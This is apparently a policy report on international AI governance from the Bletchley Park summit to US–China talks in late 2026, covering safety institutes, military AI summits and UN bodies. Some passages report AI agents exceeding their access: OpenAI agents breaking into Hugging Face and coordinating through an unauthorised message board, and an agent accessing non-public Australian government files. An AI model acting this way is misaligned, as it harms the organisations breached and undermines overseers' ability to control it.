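The number of signatories rose from 29 at Bletchley Park to 92 in New Delhi, while the safety content of the declarations shrank. Some of the increase came from longer guest lists, since Britain had deliberately invited few countries. But the Seoul texts, which were the most specific about dangerous models, were also the ones China did not sign.

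Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the stated aims again include safe use of AI, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, wants to emphasise international law and has urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers do not control AI governance. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028.

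### The network of safety institutes

The Seoul summit also led to a more permanent body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The leaders who signed the summit's annex wanted their countries' AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, to work together. The institutes formed the network in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In their mission statement, they aimed to align their technical work on safety research, testing and guidance.

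China is not a member and did not take part in the joint tests. Around the time of the Paris summit, it responded to calls for a Chinese safety institute by announcing a body that, CSIS notes, works differently from the American and British institutes. According to Tanner and colleagues, a Chinese government research academy launched a separate initiative in July 2026, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their tools for evaluating models.

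The network ran three joint testing exercises in its first year, starting in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, examined whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Weaker safety in other languages is a practical problem for any country whose citizens use a model that its developer has tested mostly in English.

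In the third exercise, the institutes studied how to test whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or create cybersecurity threats, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take a series of actions, and an evaluator has to judge those actions as well as the final answer. A main purpose of all three exercises was to improve testing methods, which matters because two institutes can get different results from the same model if they set up their tests differently.

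The United States is missing from the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises, but it stayed in the network. American representatives attended the directors' meeting in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the US institute hosted the next one in San Diego that December.

At San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government attributed the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, gave a more political account in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science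 Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), which says CAISI takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The order of events suggests that Washington's change of direction influenced the network's new name. The Trump administration had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name and given it a new mandate by June 2025, six months before the network was renamed. But Britain, the network's other leading member, had moved first, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit.

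The network's work changed less than its name. In 2026 it met again in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, decide what records to keep and draw out a model's full abilities, since a careless test can make a capable model look harmless. Alongside the guidance, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network.

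The Trump administration continued some international work on AI safety. It held no formal talks with China, but its officials kept discussing model testing with the nine other members of the network.

### The summits on military AI

The AI summits cover only civilian uses, as the French presidency noted in the Paris statement. A separate series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers military uses. The Netherlands and South Korea started it in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley Park.

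About 2,000 delegates came to The Hague, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), and governments agreed on a Call to Action for the responsible use of military AI. The United States and China both signed. The text was modest and not legally binding, and critics complained that it omitted AI-guided drones, as the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported. Even then, the United States preferred its own framework, which it put forward, and China recommended working through the United Nations instead.

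China was the first to stop signing. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries including the United States endorsed a Blueprint for Action. China was among about 30 that did not, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the Blueprint included the principle that humans, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi accepted much the same principle with Biden in Lima.

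The United States stopped signing at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The governments there drew up 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and rigorous testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since reached 45, including Britain. Neither the United States nor China is on it. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) points out that this was the first REAIM text without the support of either power. (Dawn's article, a Reuters report, implies that China had not endorsed the 2023 text either, but both RSIS and the South China Morning Post report that it had.)

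The fall in support has several possible causes. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself while its rivals do not.

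Chinese accounts focused on the American refusal to sign. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an article in which a Beijing Daily reporter attributed that refusal to an unwillingness to accept binding rules. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the A Coruña text was not binding. China also declined to sign, although its representative promised at the summit to contribute to the global governance of military AI.

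The Trump administration's general rejection of global governance is also only a partial explanation, since the administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration two weeks later. A likely difference is that the declaration placed no demands on the armed forces.

The A Coruña text also left out human control over nuclear weapons, although an expert commission set up by the REAIM process had wanted governments to make such control legally binding. RSIS was not surprised by the omission, because nuclear-armed states do not want outside conditions on their arsenals. As of February 2026 nobody had announced a fourth summit, but in June Ndege (2026), in *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi*, reported on plans for a meeting in Kenya, which had co-hosted the 2024 summit.

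### Summits compared with a two-country channel

The summits included companies and countries that a US–China agreement would leave out. The Seoul commitments cover Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, as well as American firms and China's Zhipu. The network can also draw on expertise from outside the US and China, as it did when Singapore and Japan helped lead the tests in different languages. It also kept working while the US and China were not talking, which a bilateral channel could not have done.

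A summit might also make it easier for Beijing to agree to something. If Sullivan is right that Beijing distrusts American proposals, a British or Indian draft should attract less suspicion. The evidence is mixed. China signed at Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, but it refused to sign the Seoul ministers' statement and the last two REAIM texts, although none of those three was simply an American proposal.

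Two governments meeting alone can more easily discuss matters that they would not share with a group of ninety. A warning about a serious AI incident may reveal a weakness in a power grid or how an intelligence agency discovered an attack. Such a warning also has to arrive quickly, whereas summits take place about once a year. The summits are civilian and do not cover nuclear or other military decisions.

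China has twice agreed with the United States on a point about military AI soon after declining a multilateral text on the subject, first in Lima and again in November 2026, nine months after A Coruña. In the second case, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to Bessent's account in a Reuters report that Defense News published. Each agreement covered a single point, however, while the REAIM documents contained many principles, and China may have objected to other parts of them. This suggests that Beijing will deal directly with Washington on military AI, but it does not show that bilateral talks produce stronger commitments.

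Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange best practices for model evaluation, and CAISI has already helped write such practices with the network. The guidance explains how to run tests but does not reveal any particular model's weaknesses, so American officials could share it with Beijing at little risk. They would first have to reconcile sharing it with CAISI's stated aim of using the network to counter authoritarian influence.

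## AI at the United Nations

When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese wanted the United Nations to lead in governing AI, while the Americans called only for a global consensus. The two governments cooperated more at UN headquarters in New York, where each put a resolution on AI to the General Assembly between March and July 2024 and supported the other's.

### The two resolutions of 2024

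Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on a subject like AI are recommendations that no government has to follow, which makes them easier to support. Members adopted both of these resolutions without a vote.

The United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, and China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. The Assembly encouraged governments and companies to test AI systems and fix their weaknesses before release, to respect human rights when designing and using them, and to help poorer countries gain access to them, but left each country to choose its own rules. That December, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British diplomat James Kariuki thanked the United States for the resolution and for its leadership in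 governing AI.

China drafted the second resolution, 78/311, which was adopted on 1 July 2024. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. It dealt with capacity-building, which means helping developing countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. The resolution did not mention chip export controls, but a Chinese diplomat could easily cite that phrase against them.

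Both texts left out military AI and promised help to developing countries. They differed mainly in emphasis. The Americans put safeguards first, while the Chinese concentrated on access and offered less on testing.

The United States and China probably backed each other's resolutions because neither resolution required them to change policy and refusing would have been awkward. Both were also courting developing countries, which make up most of the General Assembly and wanted the help that both resolutions promised. And each needed the other's support to present its own resolution as the view of the whole world.

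However, this mutual support is weak evidence of agreement on safety. Neither resolution dealt with the extreme risks of advanced models that American officials tried to discuss in Geneva. The Chinese delegation there showed little interest in those risks, two months after China co-sponsored the American resolution.

### From the Global Digital Compact to two new bodies

In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that is part of the broader Pact for the Future. In it, they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325 in August 2025, and the dialogue formally began at a meeting in New York on 25 September, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025).

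Trump had by then been president for seven months, and his administration did not ask for a vote on resolution 79/325. On the same day, however, the American representative demanded a recorded vote on cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet republics, then cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

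The administration made its objections public about a month later, at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reported. In February 2026, when the Assembly came to appoint the panel's members, the United States did ask for a vote and voted no.

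| Date | Decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, on safe and trustworthy AI | Drafted it | Co-sponsored it |
| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, on capacity-building | Co-sponsored it | Drafted it |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the panel and the dialogue | Did not ask for a vote | Joined the consensus |
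| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | Asked for a vote and voted against | Voted for |

The Assembly never held a separate vote on the dialogue. The American representative used the February vote to object to both the panel and the dialogue, calling them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which left some room for a different one, but she does not seem to have said what the United States would accept.

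The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to Russia's nominee, who Ukraine's representative said had close links to Russian state institutions.

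### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve until February 2029. The UN Secretary-General recommended them from more than 2,600 candidates who answered an open call, and the General Assembly appointed everyone he recommended. Members do not represent their governments or employers. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who coordinated the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

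The panel's task is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and to report once a year. Its mandate does not include testing models or inspecting companies, so it depends on what developers and other researchers publish. It also does not tell governments what to do. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs left policy recommendations out of the first report because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

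The panel reviews published research and makes no recommendations, so it can hardly regulate or stifle anyone. The American charge of overreach makes more sense as a worry that other governments could use the panel's findings to argue for rules. British and European diplomats supported the panel but were concerned about its independence. Britain's representative wanted the members to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

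The panel's preliminary report appeared about a week before the first Global Dialogue. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling those agents lagged behind. The panel also warned that governments need evidence to act, but that clear evidence may come too late.

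The panel can work faster than its annual schedule suggests, because it also publishes short briefs on single topics. A brief in September 2026 covered the break-in at Hugging Face that July and described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The panel concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people could reliably keep such systems under control, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Within about two months of the break-in, governments that could not have investigated it themselves had an account from scientists who worked for neither OpenAI nor the US government.

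### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments that companies, scientists and campaign groups also attend. It lasts at most two days a year and is held alongside other UN events in Geneva or New York, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who for 2026 were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Participants exchange views and national experience, and the co-chairs then write a summary. The Dialogue does not adopt rules, and the summary does not bind governments.

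The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first AI forum at which all 193 member states sat at one table, but although all were invited, not all attended. Still, almost twice as many countries took part as at the A Coruña summit on military AI five months earlier.

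The programme had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the gaps in access between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights (United Nations, 2026). In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that helped run the event. The governments' ranking is not surprising, since most UN members are developing countries with little AI industry of their own, but it limits what a forum led by governments is likely to do about frontier models.

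The co-chairs published their summary on 8 September. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could do a great deal for development, if governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights throughout an AI system's life, and above all protect children.
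- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes, but it is not one of these four areas. The delegates may well have discussed frontier risks at length, but the co-chairs apparently did not find enough common ground on them to report.

Washington sent a fairly junior representative, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office. She gave a speech about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. The administration was taking part in a process it had called an overreach five months earlier, but at a level that committed it to very little. Two months later, American officials discussed AI with their Chinese counterparts in New York. The administration was therefore willing to attend a general discussion of AI governance that included China before it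 held formal talks with China alone.

China had supported the Dialogue since its creation. In February its representative asked the Scientific Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue", and most governments later asked the same of the Dialogue. China had also proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai later in July to establish it.

The United States was building a group of its own. Less than two weeks before the Dialogue, it and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. Both powers took part in the universal forum but put more effort into smaller groups they could lead.

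### The Security Council takes up loss of control

The Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto them. The United States can therefore block any resolution on AI in the Council. The General Assembly can pass one over American objections, but it would not be binding.

The Security Council first met on AI in July 2023, with Britain chairing. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported that China warned against letting AI become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted* (Lederer, 2023) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members they could not trust the leading companies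 to guarantee the safety of their systems. In December 2024 Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, chaired another meeting, which the United Nations described as a signature event of America's Council presidency. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI nine months later.

France called the Council meeting of 23 September 2026, during the week when world leaders gather for the General Assembly. That week, 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University. The institute describes the Council meeting as the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

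The French argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. An anonymous European diplomat gave another reason in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, asking whether algorithms interacting with each other might one day start a war.

Four outsiders spoke: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their requests. All four wanted better international arrangements for disclosing AI incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted fast, accurate reporting and secure channels for governments, operators of critical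 infrastructure and technical experts to warn each other of new threats. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that affect global security, and Delangue wanted companies to share the full records of what their agents did.

Altman and Amodei also asked for common standards for testing frontier models. Clark had made a similar point to the Council three years earlier, when he called better testing the most useful thing governments could work on. Amodei went further than Altman. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify that states keep their commitments, which Biden and Xi had not attempted in Lima.

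*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio made the most demanding proposal, a licensing system for frontier AI. Altman came close to this in principle, telling the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. In these accounts, he did not ask for an international body with the power to stop them.

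The companies had their own interests in the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to follow any standards that governments agreed on, but large firms can usually bear the cost of compliance more easily than small competitors. Delangue, whose company's business is hosting openly released models, argued for such models and against what he called "fear-based narratives". Hugging Face's own experience also supported his argument. It had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because that model was less restricted than comparable American ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

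Kratsios rejected any move towards global governance. He accepted international dialogue, but only to share best practices that countries could use at home. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he told the Council, as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

The four other permanent members took quite different positions. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, took the position furthest from the American one. He compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and urged countries to write common rules within the UN.

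Britain was more careful. In his *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, Ed Miliband called for "a single set of global principles and standards" and said governments could not leave public safety to companies. But he did not ask for a UN regulator. He praised Britain's cooperation with the United States on testing and promised to put AI at the centre of the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. An agreement there would need American support, so Miliband was looking for an approach that Washington might accept.

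China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better emergency response and more cross-border cooperation. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and said AI should not become a game for rich countries. Beijing does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China risks little by taking this position as long as the United States blocks such oversight, and it wins approval from developing countries, so it is hard to tell how much outside inspection of its own laboratories China would accept.

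Russia's deputy representative, Alexander Lepkin, wanted humans to stay in control of AI but thought each state should decide on the controls for itself, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting. That second view was closer to Washington's. He also insisted that talks on AI take place between governments, which would presumably leave less room for people like Altman and Amodei. Even if the United States dropped its objection to binding rules, Russia might still veto them.

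The meeting was a briefing, a format in which members normally make speeches and do not vote. The idea that all four guests supported made progress outside the Council that week. By 25 September the United States and China had agreed to set up their incident channel. The Trump administration was thus willing to accept incident notification with one other country while rejecting global governance in the fifteen-member Council.

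### Whether a universal forum is too broad

Critics of the UN's role can cite the UN's own report and meetings. According to the panel's preliminary report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. An agreement between the two would cover most of the capacity to train frontier models, and they could reach it without satisfying 191 other governments. The Dialogue meets for two days a year, and most governments attend wanting help with capacity. Some of the experts Tanner and colleagues gathered in July found the Geneva discussion abstract.

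Even people who favour the UN accept much of this. Camelli and de Mooij, of the Center on International Cooperation, wrote a chapter of *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) on why the UN must lead. But the center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) concedes that the inclusiveness which makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement harder, and that governments may struggle to agree on more than the minimum they can all accept. The center runs a programme to defend multilateral cooperation, which makes this concession somewhat more credible.

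The counterargument is that countries without frontier laboratories still bear the risks. On the day of the Council meeting, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics website in June and accessed non-public files. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily have protected Australia. Since the incident channel links only those two governments, a country in Australia's position would have to rely on the company, its own monitoring or American goodwill. Most countries have neither Australia's alliance with the United States nor its place in the network of safety institutes.

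This reply shows that such countries need information and some say in the rules, but not that a meeting of 163 delegations can write technical limits for frontier models. The first Dialogue gives little reason to think it can. The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks. Sensitive warnings and methods for evaluating dangerous models suit a small group better. But a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be much weaker if it covered only the countries with frontier laboratories, because a group planning a biological attack could work from anywhere. A common definition of an AI incident would also be much weaker if only those countries adopted it, because other countries could use it to report incidents involving systems they had no part in building.

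Those tasks are modest, and the UN could attempt them without becoming the global regulator that Kratsios described. The United States could still object, as it did to a panel that only reviews research. The next opportunity is the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, where the co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities for governing AI. The Dialogue's current mandate ends with that session, so governments will also have to decide whether to renew it.

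## US–China talks in Trump's second term: Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen

In the same week as the Security Council meeting of September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They had already met in South Korea and Beijing, and they met again in Shenzhen in November. The two governments' accounts of these meetings seldom match.

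| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, autumn 2025 | No mention of AI | Xi saw "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | No mention of AI in writing; Trump and Bessent spoke about it on television | The leaders agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Officials agreed to set up a dialogue, and the US proposed a notification mechanism | Officials held a first dialogue on AI |
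| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | SI Dialogue, with the next exchange by November; incident channel | AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November; incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" and human involvement in major military action, both announced orally | Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for human control of AI |

At first China reported more about the talks than the United States did. By November American officials were reporting more, and they described two agreements on AI that China's account does not mention.

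### One remark in 2025

According to Geopolitechs, many people expected Washington to restart some kind of AI safety dialogue with Beijing after Trump returned to office, but his government remained unenthusiastic. The two countries' dealings over AI were mostly about chips and computing power. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting of officials on AI risk that year.

US and Chinese officials both spoke about AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, while Chinese vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu asked the major powers to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. Ma also warned that terrorists could misuse AI, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. Eight months later, Bessent gave much the same danger as his reason for talks, so the two governments shared at least one concern well before they agreed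 to discuss it.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn, for the first time in Trump's second term. Xi told Trump that their countries had good prospects for cooperation in AI and other fields, but did not elaborate. The American side did not acknowledge that AI had come up. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) begins its account of the deal with Chinese commitments on fentanyl, rare earths and American chip companies.

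Concordia AI thought Xi's remark might show that China wanted to continue the dialogue last held in Geneva. This is possible, but the remark is weak evidence for it, because Xi did not mention safety or a meeting of officials. He could have meant cooperation on the joint AI research that Chinese officials had proposed in Geneva. Xi took a more practical step when he announced that AI would be on the agenda when China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026.

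### The Beijing summit

Some Chinese scholars asked for talks more directly in early 2026. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the two governments to revive their official dialogue, according to aisafetychina. The following month, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither spoke for the government, but Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, did. Shortly before Trump's visit in May, he suggested a "race to the top" on safety and said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off".

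Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced the dialogue on 19 May, four days after the summit ended, when a reporter asked about it at a regular briefing. He said the leaders had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between governments. He did not say what it would cover, who would attend or when it would start.

Bessent was more specific, saying in a CNBC interview transcribed by Geopolitechs that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. He also named the planned AI talks as one of the summit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment. The White House nonetheless left AI out of its 17 May fact sheet on the summit, and nobody appears to have explained why.

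Trump sounded less sure than Bessent. When Fox News asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he answered "That could be" and repeated his doubts about guardrails between rivals, but a moment later said, "we want to have some guardrails."

After the Beijing meeting, both governments expected their officials to hold talks, but they had not publicly agreed on what to discuss. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, which would not necessarily restrict what either government does with its own models. Xie's remark about brakes suggests a wider discussion, possibly including the checks developers make before releasing a model.

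### The delay until September

Bessent's forecast of four to eight weeks would have put the first meeting between mid-June and mid-July. The Chinese side never confirmed this timetable. In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report, based on five anonymous sources, that the governments were now planning talks for September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent was to lead the American delegation, but the date, place, agenda and other participants had not been decided.

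One of the sources said that China would spend the next month deciding which ministries should send officials. Reuters also reported that China wanted technical rather than political discussions. If that is right, Beijing had changed its approach since Geneva. But the September meeting was not obviously technical. The Chinese officials named in reports of it were He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of economic relations with the United States, and Li Chenggang, his top trade negotiator.

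### New York

Bessent and He met in New York on Sunday 20 September, a few days before Xi arrived in Washington. After several hours of talks on trade, investment and AI, Bessent told reporters that the two sides had agreed to set up a dialogue to seek a common understanding of goals and threats, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The United States had also proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents. Bessent said he wanted more transparency between what he called the number one and number two AI powers. It is unclear how much of the day the officials spent on AI.

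China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting differently. Its spokesperson, He Yadong, told reporters on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, Global Times reported. The spokesperson spent one sentence on the dialogue, after a longer list that included tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council, and did not mention the American proposal for a notification mechanism.

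The Americans said they had agreed to create a dialogue, while the Chinese said they had already held one. If Bessent's version is right, the new dialogue had not yet convened when the leaders met in Washington, and it may still not have convened by December.

Greer, who attended with Bessent, said that American export controls were not on the agenda when the officials discussed AI. If his account is complete, this was a change from Geneva, where Chinese officials had steered the conversation towards those controls. The change may have been easier because the same delegations were also negotiating over trade that day, so Chinese officials could complain about chips in the trade talks.

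Around the same time, two American officials gave some idea of what Washington wanted. Kratsios told Fox News that the key subject was "avoiding shared risks". A few days earlier, Bessent had told Axios that he was also open to discussing how to avoid a "bifurcation of our two systems", presumably meaning a split into separate American and Chinese AI technologies. Neither suggested that the two countries should slow AI development.

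### The Washington agreement

Trump lowered expectations before the summit. He wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). His claim about China had some basis, since its foreign ministry had dismissed as "fear-mongering" American technology leaders' calls to pace AI development, The Business Times reported. But Xi himself sounded more cautious at the White House on 24 September, where he said that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to manage AI for good and to keep its development under human control.

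The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September. Beijing did not comment immediately, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, but confirmed the dialogue and the channel the next day. Xinhua announced them in a brief urgent item, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Mint reported that the dialogue and channel were part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariffs and a trade council.

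ChinaTechNews quotes the American and Chinese texts one after the other, and they match so closely that officials probably negotiated the wording in advance. They are therefore the closest thing to a joint text on AI from Trump's second term, and better evidence than anything either side said about AI in May or November.

The text commits the governments to little. They will "exchange views on risks and benefits" of the technology. They did not name the agencies that would take part, list topics, or say how often they would hold the dialogue after November. Bessent's original purpose, keeping powerful models from non-state actors, is not in the text.

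The scope is also broader than the one Biden and Xi set at Woodside, which covered risk and safety. China could use the word "benefits" to bring up its access to American technology. The two sides could equally use it to begin with an easier subject, such as AI in medicine, which Trump had praised in his Fox interview.

The two governments also disagreed slightly about the name. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry, in its reply about the wording, added that all parties could "seek consensus in light of the latest situation", which suggests that it did not think they had already reached one. The disagreement seems harmless, but it shows that the White House could report an agreement in writing that Beijing did not quite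 confirm.

Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in Washington but thought new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### What the incident channel is for

Bessent presented the notification mechanism as a US proposal, but two Chinese scholars had suggested something similar in May, around the time of the Beijing summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wanted ways for the governments to communicate about AI incidents. According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University recommended incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. Cai's condition was that the exchange be mutual and that China not have to fit into a framework defined by the United States alone. A channel in which each side warns the other meets that condition, at least on paper, which may be one reason Beijing accepted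 it within a week.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some reports compared the channel to a Cold War "red telephone". The comparison conveys the channel's purpose but suggests more than the governments have announced. Berkowitz pointed out that an incident had not been defined and that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not establish who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

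American descriptions of what the channel would carry have also changed. In New York Bessent spoke of national security incidents. The White House then wrote of "SI incidents", which could include almost any failure, and in November Bessent spoke of serious ones. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why the wording matters. It was a serious incident by most standards, and China would have had good reason to want a warning that such agents could get out of control. But an official could reasonably decide that it was a matter for OpenAI and Hugging Face and not a threat to national security.

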